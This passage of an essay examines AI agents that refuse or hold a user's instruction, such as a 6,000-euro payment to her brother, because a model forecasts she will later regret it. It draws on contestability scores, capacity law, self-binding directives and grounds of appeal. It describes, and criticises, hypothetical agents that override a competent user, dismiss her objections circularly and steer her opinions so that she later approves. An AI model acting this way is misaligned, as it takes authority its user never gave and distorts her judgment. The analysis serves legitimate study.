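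> We have not sent the 6,000 euros you asked us to send your brother, whose rent is due on Friday. You can send the money now or ask an employee to review the hold. Our system estimates an 80% chance that you would regret this payment after thinking it over calmly for a few days. It did not estimate whether you would regret leaving his rent unpaid, and we have not checked how accurate its estimates are. It used your savings balance (7,000 euros), your message in January about saving more, and surveys of people who gave large sums to relatives. We would have sent the money if your balance had been above 30,000 euros, or if we held payments only when the estimated chance of regret was at least 85%.

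The first paragraph gives her the information she needs before Friday, even if she reads no further. The second lets her notice that the balance is missing a zero. It also describes what would have happened under a different company threshold, so she can see that the hold depended on the company's choice as well as on facts about her.

She may have questions that the notice does not answer. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* argues that systems should explain their decisions progressively, in conversation with people, and assess the objections they raise. An agent could easily do this, but its answers about the hold should come from the stored record, because otherwise it might invent a better justification each time she objected.

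### Scoring contestability

Developers may want a way to measure whether they have done enough. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, propose a Contestability Assessment Score between 0 and 1, based on a questionnaire about eight properties. The system's score for each property, *s*, is divided by the maximum possible score and multiplied by a weight, *λ*, and the results are added together:

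CAS = Σ *λ* × (*s* / *s*max)

Explainability has the largest weight, at 0.30. Openness to contestation, traceability and built-in safeguards have 0.12 each, while adaptivity and auditing have 0.10 each. Ease of contestation and the quality of explanations have 0.07 each.

The questionnaire is a helpful list of things to check, but the total score can mislead. Moreira and colleagues give 0.551 to a hypothetical hospital system that helps diagnose chest X-rays, although patients have no way to appeal. A loan system that lets applicants appeal gets only 0.44 (its listed component scores add up to 0.513, which is still lower). Informing patients of their rights, creating a formal appeals process and making several other easy changes would raise the hospital system's score only to 0.622.

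The method is especially unsuited to overrides that people aren't told about. Notifications are one of ten items under ease of contestation, so they account for only 0.007 of the total score. An agent that never told anyone about an override, but explained itself well when asked, could therefore score close to 1. The questionnaire also has a question about the system's level of autonomy, and one of the levels is a system that informs people only on request, but the answer does not affect the score.

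Adding up the scores for each property lets strengths in one area make up for a fatal weakness in another. For overrides, it would make more sense to give a system a score of zero if it doesn't notify the person. Moreira and colleagues come closer to this in their formal definition of contestability, which includes the success rate of the group that is least successful at contesting decisions. People who never hear about a decision would have a success rate of zero, but the score used in the case studies leaves this term out.

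### The privacy cost of a good record

Moreira and colleagues' questionnaire gives full marks for record-keeping only to systems that store detailed logs for a sufficient period, such as a year or more. Keeping such logs of overrides means keeping an intimate profile of the person. The woman's record shows how much money she has, what she wrote in January and how a company expects her to feel about helping her brother. Records of a hundred overrides could show what she eats, whom she argues with and which of her decisions a company considers unwise.

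A divorcing spouse might ask a court for that profile, an insurer might want to buy it, and a thief might steal it. Notices can also reveal too much. If one appears on a shared tablet, her brother may learn that her agent classifies spending on him as a bad use of money.

He also has an interest in the record, which might include an earlier loan he failed to repay. He never agreed to let his sister's agent assess him, and if she can see all the evidence about her, she may also see private information about him.

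The record creates only part of this exposure. The agent already had her messages and transactions, and deleting the record would not remove them. The record adds predictions and the evidence selected to support them. Hiding these from her would protect the company more than her privacy.

Forecasting gives companies a reason to collect more personal data, but the evidence that more data improve forecasts is mixed. Long interviews improved predictions in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, but long questionnaires barely did in the test by Peng and colleagues. A company should have to show that the extra data improve its forecasts before it uses accuracy to justify collecting them.

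Several design choices would reduce the risk. The company could store the record on the customer's own device or encrypt it with a key that she controls. It could refer to the January message instead of copying it, although the evidence would then disappear if she deleted the message. It could delete most records once the appeal period ended and keep only anonymous figures on how often its forecasts were right. Those figures would let auditors check the system's calibration, but they would not help a customer who first noticed a pattern of overrides two years later. She should be able to have her own records kept longer, since she bears most of the risk of keeping them and would suffer most of the harm if they were lost.

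## Who may appeal

*Standing* is the right to bring an appeal. The person whose instruction the agent overrode has the clearest claim to it, because the decision concerns her own affairs and is supposed to follow her values. The GDPR likewise gives the right to contest an automated decision to the person subject to it, who is the woman in the savings example.

She should still be able to appeal even if she gets around the hold by paying her brother through her bank. The money would no longer be in dispute, but the agent would still have the forecast on file and might block her next gift.

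### Relatives with something to lose

The brother may suffer most from the hold, but he probably cannot appeal it. The agent was deciding about his sister, and he has no right to a gift. If he could appeal in his own name, he could keep demanding the money after his sister had changed her mind. He may have separate GDPR rights over anything the agent stored about him, such as a record of an unpaid loan. Correcting that record might change the forecast, but it would not entitle him to the payment.

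In the savings example, the woman's brother could still be a useful witness. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which governs decisions for people in England and Wales who cannot make their own, similarly has decision-makers consult relatives about the person's best interests, not about what the relatives themselves stand to gain or lose. The woman should choose whether the company contacts her brother, because a call would reveal that her agent had doubts about helping him.

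Other relatives may want the hold to stay. Suppose her husband hopes to retire on the same savings. If the money is hers alone, he could not have stopped her from sending it at a bank counter, and her agent's forecast that she would regret it should not give him a veto. If they own the account jointly, he may have a legal claim, but it comes from his ownership, not from her predicted regret. Letting a husband defend the override would also give a controlling one a new way to keep his wife from her own money.

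### The presumption of capacity

Someone else should normally appeal for a person only if she cannot do it herself. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires everyone to assume that she has *capacity*, the ability to make the decision in question, unless someone establishes that she lacks it. Nobody may treat her as unable to decide until all practicable help has failed, and an unwise decision alone does not show that she is unable. Others may decide in her best interests only if she lacks capacity, and they must consider whether a less restrictive option would work as well.

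A forecast of regret does not measure a person's capacity to decide. A woman who wants to help with her brother's rent may understand exactly what the gift would do to her savings, weigh that against his need, and still be 80% likely to regret sending it. Someone with severe dementia may lack the capacity to make a choice that she would never regret.

The act does not stop a company from selling an agent that refuses instructions. But if a doctor cannot overrule a competent adult because her decision is unwise, it is hard to see why a software company should be able to overrule her because she may later think it unwise. The company's best answer is that she asked to be restrained, which makes the dispute about her consent.

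The company might also be tempted to treat her request as a sign of confusion. Ruck Keene (2026), a barrister, warns in *Advance Decisions* about the "protection imperative", the pull professionals feel towards whichever outcome protects a vulnerable person. This pull can lead them to set the threshold for capacity too high. An agent that looked for signs of incapacity only when it predicted regret would have the same bias.

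### Appeals for people who need a representative

Some people need help to appeal. Their representative could be someone they chose earlier or, in England and Wales, a deputy whom the Court of Protection appoints to make decisions about their property or welfare. The court's president, Cobb (2026), describes its power to appoint deputies in *HB (Appointment of Personal Welfare Deputy), Re*.

A representative may disagree with the person about whether to appeal. 39 Essex Chambers' *Re RD & Ors* (2016) summarises a ruling on this problem in the cases of five care home residents. If a resident wants a court to review her detention, her representative must bring the case without considering whether it is in her best interests. The resident needs to understand only that the court can decide she should not be subject to her current care arrangements.

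If the resident does not understand even that, the representative must work out whether she would want to apply. *Objections, DOLS and the Court of Protection* (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, 2016) reproduces the judge's guidance, which lists evidence such as how often she asks to leave, whether she packs her bags and whether she is sedated. The representative must also consider independently whether the detention is justified, and can go to court over it even if she has not objected. Her best interests matter for this second decision.

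This division of duties would work well for overrides. Suppose a man with dementia keeps asking his AI agent to buy a train ticket to his old home, and the agent keeps refusing. His daughter, who is his representative, may be relieved, and she may have installed the agent herself. She should still pass on his objection and let a reviewer decide.

Parents have a similar conflict if they chose the settings that restrain their child. An older child should be able to ask another adult to appeal. The Mental Health Act 2025 similarly lets detained patients in England and Wales choose a *nominated person* to represent their interests. The law firm Irwin Mitchell notes that this person must be at least 18 if the patient is under 16.

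### Instructions meant to bind a later self

Psychiatric and medical law offer the closest existing practice to overriding a person's wishes on behalf of her later self. In England and Wales, an adult can make an *advance decision* to refuse a particular treatment in case she later loses the capacity to refuse it. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a valid and applicable advance decision has the same effect as a refusal made at the time of treatment. To refuse life-sustaining treatment, she must put the decision in writing, sign it in front of a witness and state that it applies even if her life is at risk.

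The person who made the decision can withdraw it at any time while she has capacity, and need not do so in writing. It has no effect while she can still choose for herself, so it never overrides a refusal or consent she gives while she has capacity.

What a person does after losing capacity can still invalidate her advance decision. The decision is invalid if she has done something "clearly inconsistent" with it remaining her fixed decision. Ruck Keene considers a narrow reading that would count only what she did before losing capacity, but this could oblige doctors to withhold treatment from a patient who was begging for it. The Court of Protection has since held that later acts can count. In another case, a judge thought that a few fleeting statements accepting treatment would not have been enough to invalidate the decision. A person also cannot give a binding instruction to ignore any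 future behaviour that contradicts her advance decision.

People with conditions such as bipolar disorder use *self-binding directives*, or Ulysses contracts, to consent in advance to compulsory treatment that they expect to refuse in a crisis (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023, *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*). The name comes from the *Odyssey*, in which Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas for release, so that he can hear the Sirens' song without being lured to his death.

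Dutch law has provided for self-binding directives since 2008. An independent physician first checks that the person has capacity. The person specifies the treatment, the circumstances that should trigger it and how long it may last. In a crisis, a second psychiatrist reviews the case and a judge must authorise the treatment. According to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025), the person can revoke the directive only under the conditions that applied when they made it. Refusing treatment during a crisis therefore does not by itself cancel the directive.

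These safeguards slow the process. Scholten and colleagues report that authorisation can take more than four weeks, a serious problem for a tool meant to allow early treatment. A Dutch interview study with the same main title found that few people complete these directives and that clinicians rarely provide compulsory care based on them.

Many patients nevertheless support self-binding directives. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed the reasons 565 people with the condition gave for their views. Of these, 82% endorsed the directives, mostly because they thought illness distorted their thinking. Another 12% rejected them, and 40% of this group said their thinking when unwell could still be valid. Only about 6% of the people invited completed the wider survey, so those with strong views may be overrepresented.

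England and Wales have no specific law on self-binding directives. The Mental Health Act 2025 will require health bodies to help people write *advance choice documents*, which record their wishes about psychiatric care in case they later lack capacity. Rethink Mental Illness' *The Mental Health Act 2025* reports that the act's main terms are not expected to take effect before 2027.

The table compares these documents with two ways in which an agent might come to restrain its user.

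| Basis for the restraint | Who wrote it | When it applies | Who can cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| English advance decision | The patient | After she loses capacity | The patient, while she has capacity |
| Dutch self-binding directive | The patient, with her clinician | In the crisis she described, if a judge agrees | The patient, under the conditions for making one |
| Earlier instruction to an agent | The user | In the situation she described | The user, under OpenAI's published rule |
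| Value forecast | The company's model | When its confidence passes a threshold | The company, or the user if it gives her a switch |

A directive records a decision the person made, while a value forecast is a company's prediction of a decision she has not made and may never make. Even if the woman had written "never let me lend money to family" in January, English law on advance decisions would offer no model for enforcing it against her on Tuesday, because she still has capacity.

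The case for binding a competent adult is strongest when he knows in advance that he will want to gamble at three in the morning. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* notes that such contracts are usually meant to apply even though the patient will probably still be legally competent. But Scholten and colleagues consider it impermissible to override a competent refusal of treatment, and *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* proposes a directive that clinicians can enforce only once the person has lost capacity. A short delay that the gambler chose himself is easier to defend than a lock, because he can still place the bet when the delay ends.

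The user must also have chosen the terms. Ruck Keene describes a man with motor neurone disease who could communicate only by moving his eyes. He used a form downloaded from the internet to make an advance decision to have life-sustaining treatment withdrawn. A professional entered a date in the form's "valid until" box without asking him, and the court finished hearing the case only the day before that date. The judge found that he had never agreed to a time limit. An agent's setup screen could create the same problem if it pre-filled a regret threshold.

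### Who speaks for the later self

The company claims it held the payment for the sake of the woman's later self, after she has had a few quiet days to think. That later self cannot take part in the appeal to support or oppose the hold, so whoever designs the appeal has to decide whether anyone should represent her.

The simplest approach is to have nobody separately represent the person's future self. The person whose wishes were overridden gives their reasons, the company that runs the AI gives its own, and a reviewer decides. The person has good reason to consider their future self, since they will have to live with the result. This works less well for a gambler appealing a blocked bet at three in the morning, because he will argue for the bet and nobody will argue against it on behalf of his future self. But if he asked for restraint earlier, the reviewer can read that instruction instead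 of guessing what he will think next week.

The company could instead use the override record as testimony from the woman's later self. The agent creates the record before the dispute, so nobody can tailor it to the appeal. However, the record contains the forecast she is challenging, so a reviewer who also treated the record as her later self's testimony would count that forecast twice.

An appointed advocate could be more independent. In *Re PW*, the Court of Protection had to decide whether doctors could give a blood transfusion to Mrs W, a Jehovah's Witness who had refused one in an advance decision and could no longer choose for herself. Her children supported the transfusion. The Official Solicitor, a public official acting for her, argued that the court should respect her refusal because she had not withdrawn it and had been a Witness for many years, according to Law & Religion UK's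 *Jehovah's Witnesses, blood transfusions and capacity* (2021). The judge found that the advance decision was no longer valid and that a transfusion was in her best interests.

The Official Solicitor spoke for an earlier self who had left a document and years of religious practice as evidence. An advocate for the savings customer's later self would have no instructions or behaviour to guide them, and would have to rely on the company's forecast or their own view of what was sensible.

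An advocate should not assume that the person would later support the override. Psychiatrists sometimes justify compulsory treatment with the "thank you" test, the expectation that patients will be grateful afterwards. *Coercion in psychiatric care* cites a review in which between 33% and 81% of patients later thought that their involuntary admission was justified or their treatment beneficial.

*Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* (McLaughlin, Giacco and Priebe, 2016) followed 2,030 involuntary patients in ten European countries. Of the 1,353 interviewed after three months, 62.6% approved of their admission, and the rest were neutral or disapproved. A third of the patients were not interviewed, so the figure for the whole group could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. Clinicians had judged these people ill enough to detain, and many still did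 not come to agree. A company that blocks healthy adults' payments has even less reason to expect them to approve afterwards.

For a payment due on Friday, an advocate would probably also take too long and cost too much. The woman should speak for herself, with the record as evidence for the reviewer to test. Advocates are better kept for serious decisions about people who cannot speak for themselves. English law already limits them similarly. East Sussex County Council's *A guide to the Mental Capacity Act 2005* explains that people who lack capacity and have no family or friends must have an advocate for decisions about serious medical treatment or a long stay in hospital or a care home. Any advocate for the woman's later self should be free to oppose the override, since that self might be furious that the rent went unpaid.

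### Complaints on behalf of a group

A faulty forecast can affect thousands of people, for example if a model wrongly predicts that most women over 70 will regret gifts to relatives. Article 80(1) of the GDPR, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*, lets people authorise a suitable not-for-profit body to complain to a data protection authority or go to court for them. The body can also claim compensation for them if national law allows it. Such a complaint, made by an association on behalf of drivers, led to the Uber fine.

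People who never learn of an override cannot authorise anyone to challenge it. Article 80(2) of the GDPR, in ISW Legal's *Chapter 8 · Remedies, Liability and Sanctions*, addresses this by letting EU member states allow non-profit data protection bodies to act without anyone's authorisation, except to claim compensation. In Britain, according to *Article 80 Representation of data subjects*, these bodies can do so only if the government provides for it.

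Two rulings in a German consumer federation's lawsuit against Meta made this route more useful. In 2022, the Court of Justice of the EU held in C-319/20 that national law may allow a consumer association to sue without authorisation. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Meta Platforms Ireland Summary* (2022) explains that the data processing need only be liable to affect people's rights, and Chambers and Partners adds that the association does not have to identify those people first. In July 2024, the Court held in C-757/22 that failing to give people the information the GDPR requires can be grounds for such a case, according to Taylor Wessing (2024).

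An association could therefore sue a company that hid its forecasting from all its customers. The case would be harder if the company had described the forecasts in its privacy notice but had not told customers when it held their payments. The company might then have met its general duty to inform people, and the association would have to show that not disclosing each hold broke another rule.

The association would also need evidence of what happened inside the company. A recent Irish ruling makes this somewhat easier. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties is suing Microsoft over its advertising system, and Dillon Eustace's *Representative Actions Update* (2026) reports that the court divided the burden of proof. The council must first show that Microsoft is a controller and that the GDPR applies to its processing. Microsoft must then prove that it met its obligations. In a case about overrides,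 the company might dispute most strongly whether it was the controller, because no court has settled that question.

The European Commission's list of organisations that can bring consumer cases across EU borders grew from 76 at the end of 2025 to 81 in June 2026, according to Mondaq's *Representative Actions In Ireland* (2026). But the Irish court admitted the Microsoft case in May 2025 and was still deciding preliminary questions more than a year later, so a group action would be too slow to help someone whose rent is due on Friday.

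A group action is better suited to making a company correct its model and tell everyone affected. It should not automatically release every held payment, because some customers will have changed their minds. Each customer should still be able to decide whether to send the money and to appeal if the agent refuses.

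## On what grounds an override can be challenged

The *grounds* of an appeal are the kinds of error or wrong it may be based on. If the rules list none, the woman in the savings example can say only that she disagrees with the hold, and the company can reply that it expected her to disagree. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right to contest a decision but doesn't list any grounds, so whoever designs an appeal against overrides will have to find them elsewhere.

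Courts that review government decisions have the most experience with this. In Britain, the usual starting point is the House of Lords' *In re the Council of Civil Service Unions and others* (1984), known as the GCHQ case. The government had barred staff at GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, from national trade unions without consulting anyone first. One of the judges, Lord Diplock, sorted the grounds for challenging official decisions into three groups:

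- *Illegality*: the official misunderstood the law that gives them their power, or went beyond it.
- *Irrationality*: the decision defies logic or accepted moral standards so badly that no sensible person could have made it.
- *Procedural impropriety*: the official acted unfairly or broke the rules of procedure.

Diplock thought British courts might later add *proportionality*, which several other European countries already recognised. It requires that a measure do no more harm than its purpose justifies.

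American courts can set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious". Pierce (2026) quotes the leading test, from the 1983 case *State Farm*. An agency normally fails the test if it relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence, or reached a wholly implausible conclusion. In *State Farm*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a road safety agency had acted arbitrarily because it had not adequately explained why it dropped a requirement for passive restraints in cars.

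The grounds for judicial review do not bind the company behind an AI agent. Lord Diplock limited judicial review to powers that come from public law, which excludes powers that rest only on a private agreement, such as the terms a customer accepts at sign-up. But a legislature could apply the same grounds to AI overrides, and a company could adopt them if it wanted people to take its appeals process seriously.

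| Ground | In the savings example | Closest ground in public law |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong facts about the person | The agent recorded savings of 7,000 euros, not 70,000 | An explanation that contradicts the evidence |
| A badly made or overconfident forecast | The agent never estimated whether she would regret not helping | Ignoring an important aspect of the problem |
| Unjustified assumptions about reflection | The company chose "a few quiet days" and gave no reason | Relying on the wrong factors |
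| No authority to override | She never agreed to let the agent hold payments | Illegality |
| Disproportionate means | The agent held the money without asking her first | Proportionality |
| Unfair procedure | She had no chance to respond before the hold | Procedural impropriety |

### Errors in the forecast

Wrong facts are the easiest ground to prove, but an error should decide the appeal only if it could have changed the result. The wrong bank balance meets this test, because the agent would have sent the money if it had recorded a balance above 30,000 euros. If the agent recorded her age as 74 when she is 75, the company should correct its records but can probably keep its forecast. Errors about other people count too. If the agent wrongly recorded that her brother never repaid an earlier loan, she may be the only person who can correct it.

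A challenge to the forecast itself would be unlikely to succeed on the ground of irrationality as Diplock defined it, because a forecast of 80% does not defy logic or morality even if the true chance of regret is 55%. The *State Farm* test is more useful because it applies to the reasons for the decision. The company would have to connect its evidence, including a January message about wanting to save more, to its conclusion that she would regret this particular gift. It would also have to explain why it estimated the chance of only one of the two regrets she might feel.

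The conditions of reflection are harder to challenge, since no fact about the woman shows that they are wrong. Perhaps 80% of people like her would regret the gift after a few quiet days at home, but only 30% after an afternoon in her brother's flat. The company should have to explain why it chose the first condition. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes that AI systems avoid worsening the factual errors behind people's preferences, and perhaps reduce them, but it excludes moral disagreements. The same limit would be useful here. A forecast could assume that she learns her brother's landlord is willing to wait, but not that she comes to believe families should look after themselves.

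There may also be no single answer to predict. Kanwal and Tran review decades of research in which people's preferences depended on how someone asked about them. For example, people like a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, though the two figures carry the same information. After her quiet days, the woman might say yes to both "Do you regret losing 6,000 euros?" and "Are you glad your brother kept his flat?" A company that forecasts only her answer to the first question has decided much of the result by choosing that question.

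### Authority, means and procedure

Unlike appeals on the other grounds, an appeal for lack of authority can succeed even if the forecast is right. Bolinder (2026) argues that American courts must identify the law that gives an agency its power, and how far that power extends, before considering whether the agency acted arbitrarily. Reviewers of overrides should follow the same order. If the woman agreed only to "help with my finances", the reviewer can release the payment without examining the forecast. If she had asked the agent to stop her gambling, it would have some authority, but not over her brother's rent.

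A reviewer assessing proportionality would consider whether the hold served its purpose, whether a milder measure would have worked, and whether the benefit justified the harm. The hold probably fails the second test, because the agent could have reminded her of what she wrote in January and asked whether she still wanted to send the money.

US agencies have a similar duty to respond to alternatives to the action they chose. According to *Responding to Alternatives*, failure to do this was the Supreme Court's main reason for striking down the first Trump administration's attempt to end DACA, which protects from deportation people who came to the country as children. Courts still apply the duty inconsistently, partly because an agency can have any number of alternatives. An AI agent has only a few, such as warning the user, asking her, or waiting until shortly before the deadline, so a company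 could explain in advance when each is not enough.

The company's best defence is that a hold keeps her options open. Kanwal and Tran want a system that is unsure of someone's preferences to preserve that person's ability to shape their own future, and it is easier for her to send the money later than to get it back from her brother. This defence works on Tuesday night, but by Saturday she has lost the option of paying the rent on time, so the same principle counts against the hold.

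On procedure, Diplock explained that someone who has long enjoyed a benefit with an official's permission can expect to keep it until the official gives a reason for withdrawing it and hears their response. If the agent had sent money to the brother four times before, his sister could reasonably expect it to do so again, or at least to hear from it before it refused.

The GCHQ staff had an expectation of this kind and still lost. The government had feared that a warning would provoke the strikes it wanted to prevent, and the judges held that national security outweighed the duty to consult. A company might likewise argue that a warning would let the woman get round the hold, but she could do so only by paying her brother through her bank, which she is entitled to do anyway. The argument has some force only for people who asked for restraint, such as the gambler.

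### When the forecast already predicts the objection

The company could use the forecast itself to answer a challenge on most of these grounds. Suppose the woman writes on Tuesday that she has thought about it and wants the money sent. The company replies that people who later regret a gift usually insist on it at first, so her message is what its system predicted. If it gives the same reply when she writes again on Wednesday and Thursday, the argument is circular, and nothing she says can count against the forecast.

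The reply is sometimes correct. An objection is evidence against the forecast only if people who would regret the payment are less likely to object than people who would not regret it. If nearly everyone in both groups protests within the hour, a quick protest should barely change the 80% forecast.

But an objection after two days of thought can lower the estimated chance of regret. Take 100 customers with an accurate 80% forecast of regret. Suppose, for illustration, that after two days 20% of those who would regret the payment still want to make it, as do 90% of those who would not. That is 16 of the 80 who would regret it and 18 of the other 20. If the woman still wants to send the money on Thursday, she is one of these 34 people, and her chance of regret is 16 in 34, or 47%. This is below the agent's 75% threshold, so the agent should release the payment.

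A reviewer can also challenge an override if the company refuses to update its forecast when the woman objects. The agent's forecast before she replies must equal the average of its forecasts after each possible reply, weighted by how likely each reply is. If "Good point, keep the money" would raise the chance of regret above 80%, then "Send it anyway" must lower it, though the drop may be tiny if almost everyone objects. A company that treats agreement as confirmation and objections as irrelevant has made a mathematical error, which a reviewer can identify without knowing anything about the woman or her brother.

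### How a later self can approve of the wrong system

If she is glad of the hold six months from now, the forecast may have been right, but the agent may also have influenced her opinion in the meantime.

Kanwal and Tran's framework shows the problem precisely. They want developers to control how AI systems change people's preferences over time, and they propose several conditions that a system should meet. One is *reflective endorsement*, which measures how dissatisfied a person is when she looks back:

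J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T)

Here τ is everything that happened over the period, including what the system did, and θ_T is the person's preferences at the end of it. D_refl is high if, by those final preferences, she would rather have had a readily available alternative. The system passes if D_refl stays within a set tolerance.

Suppose two agents each withhold the 6,000 euros, and both users' brothers lose their flats. The first agent then leaves its user alone. Six months later she still thinks she should have helped, and her dissatisfaction is 8 out of 10. The second agent spends those months sending its user stories about relatives who never repay their debts, along with cheerful updates on her savings. She comes to believe that her brother deserved to lose his flat, and her dissatisfaction is 1. With a tolerance of 3, the second agent passes and the first fails, although both made the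 same override.

Kanwal and Tran do not rely on this measure alone. They add a condition called *bounded influence*, which compares people's preferences under the system with their preferences under some baseline:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

The distance between the average outcome under the system's behaviour and the average outcome under the baseline has to stay below a cap at every point in time, and its total over time has to stay within a budget. The agent that sent the stories would fail this test if it moved its users' opinions far enough.

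Kanwal and Tran leave open the choice of baseline. If the company compared its agent with a competitor's that sends the same stories, it might measure no influence. For a held payment, the natural baseline is an agent that follows instructions without comment. Kanwal and Tran point out that a baseline without intervention suits protection against manipulation but not cases such as addiction, in which a person's existing preferences are part of the harm. A gambler might therefore need a different baseline, preferably one he chose himself.

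An agent can also change a person's later opinion without trying to. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if they were unsure beforehand. The woman might therefore feel better about a gift she chose to make than the agent expected. If the agent blocks the gift, it prevents this change in her opinion, which could have proved the agent wrong.

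### Evidence that would break the circle

The company needs evidence that its own agent did not produce. The easiest kind to get is a commitment made in advance. When the agent puts the payment on hold, it could record what would change the forecast, such as the woman still wanting to send the money at noon on Wednesday. The company could then no longer explain away her answer after hearing it.

An experiment would give better evidence. The company could randomly hold or send each payment that the agent would otherwise hold, and have an outside researcher later ask both groups of customers how they feel. If most customers whose payments were sent regret them, that supports the forecasts. If each group is content with what happened, the result supports neither policy. Random assignment is also the only practical way to measure bounded influence, which compares averages, because nobody can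 observe the same customer both with and without the agent. Customers whose payments are held would have to agree to the experiment first, while the others would not because they would get what they asked for.

The best evidence about one person may predate the agent, because the agent can't have influenced it. If she gave her brother 2,000 euros three years ago and complained about it for months, that supports a forecast that she would regret doing it again. If she told a friend it was the best money she ever spent, the company needs a strong justification for overriding her.

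### Whether a correct forecast gives authority

Even if the company has all this evidence and the woman will certainly regret the payment, it must still justify stopping her.

The proposal to forecast values from surveys does not justify an override, because its author separates prediction from prescription. A woman may know that she will regret a gift to her brother every time her car breaks down and still think that she owes it to him. An accurate forecast of her regret does not show that her choice is wrong.

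The case for the company starts from the fact that people can harm their future selves, who are not there to object. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1973) uses the term *connectedness* for the direct links between a person at different times, such as memories of earlier experiences, intentions that she later carries out, and lasting traits of character. Where these links are weak, Parfit argues, we may regard a later self as distinct from the earlier one, and earlier commitments may bind the later self less. If so, spending a later self's savings begins to look like spending someone else's, which the law prevents.

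*Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) recounts Parfit's best-known example. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit large estates in several years. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind, because he regards his ideals as essential to who he is. In middle age he changes his mind, and she refuses. Parfit approves because she made her promise to the young man, and the older one cannot release her from it.

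This is weak support for value forecasts. The wife protects her husband's earlier self from his later one, while the savings agent does the reverse. She is also keeping a promise he explicitly asked for. She is most like an agent that enforces a user's earlier instruction, and the savings agent has no such instruction.

Beck also thinks the example fails by Parfit's own rules. If the older man is too distinct from his younger self to release his wife from her promise, the young man could not give away land that his older self would inherit, because one self cannot bind another. The wife has aged too, and may no longer be the self who promised. The same reasoning works against the agent. If the woman's later self is someone else, that self has no more claim to Tuesday's savings than an heir has to a living relative's money.

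The woman will have almost exactly the same memories, intentions and character after a few quiet days, so there is hardly a separate self to protect. Parfit's theory is more relevant to a 25-year-old who wants to empty her pension. But nobody has shown that an AI can forecast one person's values 40 years ahead, so the case for protecting later selves is strongest where the forecasts have the least evidence. Society can protect later selves without forecasts, for example with a law that limits early withdrawals from everyone's pension.

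Surveys suggest that people might accept some decisions that go against their views. *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target* reports that roughly 1,000 US-based workers mostly liked the idea of settling policy through a reflective process, such as a democratic vote, long thought, or a debate among well-meaning experts. They still favoured the process even when told to assume that it had reached the opposite of their own view on abortion. This may be partly because respondents mostly expected reflection to bring society closer to their own opinions.

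However, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe found in a follow-up survey that support fell when the people deciding had political or moral views opposed to the respondent's. Support was also much lower when the decision-makers were AIs, even though they were described as benevolent and smarter than any human. A third survey, also called *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, covered personal AI assistants. Following the values of the assistant's users was popular, while following whatever the company wanted was very unpopular. Options that involved reflection, such as doing what users would do if they had a very long time to think, were generally more popular than those that did not.

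That last result gives the company little support, because approving of a rule in a survey is not the same as agreeing to have one's own payment blocked. Most respondents in the first survey were also judging processes in which people actually deliberate, whereas a value forecast only predicts the result of deliberation. The surveys and the arguments about later selves are good reasons to offer people an agent that can restrain them and to let legislatures consider limits for everyone, but they do not give a company authority over a customer who never asked to be restrained.

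### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is evenly balanced, the result depends on which side has the burden of proof. Medical law has dealt with this question for decades because relatives often claim to know what an unconscious patient would want. Under substituted judgment, the relatives or a court must decide as the patient would have.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990) describes how state courts disagreed about deciding for patients who cannot decide for themselves. In 1977, a Massachusetts court applied substituted judgment to a 67-year-old man with leukaemia and a profound intellectual disability. New York's highest court thought it unrealistic to ask what a man who had never been competent would have wanted. In 1988, it accepted only the patient's own expressed intent, reasoning that nobody should decide for another person what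 quality of life is acceptable. An Illinois court found this rule too rigid and allowed other clear and convincing evidence of a patient's intent. A value forecast goes well beyond what New York's court would allow, because its main purpose is to predict what the person has not said.

Nancy Cruzan lost consciousness in a car crash in 1983 and never regained awareness. Her parents asked the hospital to stop feeding her through a tube. About a year before the crash, she had told a housemate that she would not want to live as a "vegetable". Missouri required clear and convincing evidence of her wishes, a higher standard than in ordinary civil disputes, and the state's highest court held that this conversation was not enough. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution allowed Missouri to set that standard. It accepted that her parents were loving but saw no guarantee that their view would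 match hers.

The Court explained that a standard of proof divides the risk of error between the two sides. Missouri could place more of that risk on those who wanted to end treatment, because a wrong decision to stop could not be corrected later, as a wrong decision to continue might be.

The company might use this reasoning to defend the hold, since keeping the money in the account also preserves the status quo. But Missouri was trying to find out what Cruzan wanted because she could no longer tell anyone. The Court assumed for the case that a competent person could refuse even life-saving food and water. It thought choices made *for* someone justified stricter procedures than choices people make themselves. In the savings example, the woman has made her choice, and the company claims to know her mind better than she does. That puts the company in the position of Cruzan's parents, so it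 should carry the burden of proof.

A harder objection is that courts usually reserve the "clear and convincing evidence" standard for interests more important than money. Ordinary civil claims need only be more likely true than not, a test an 80% forecast seems to pass easily. However, the Court also noted that judges have traditionally required that standard, or a higher one, in disputes over lost wills and spoken promises to leave someone property. Those disputes are about money, but one side claims to know what another person wanted done with it and has no document to prove it. A company that relies on a forecast makes the same kind of claim, and does so against a living customer's written instruction.

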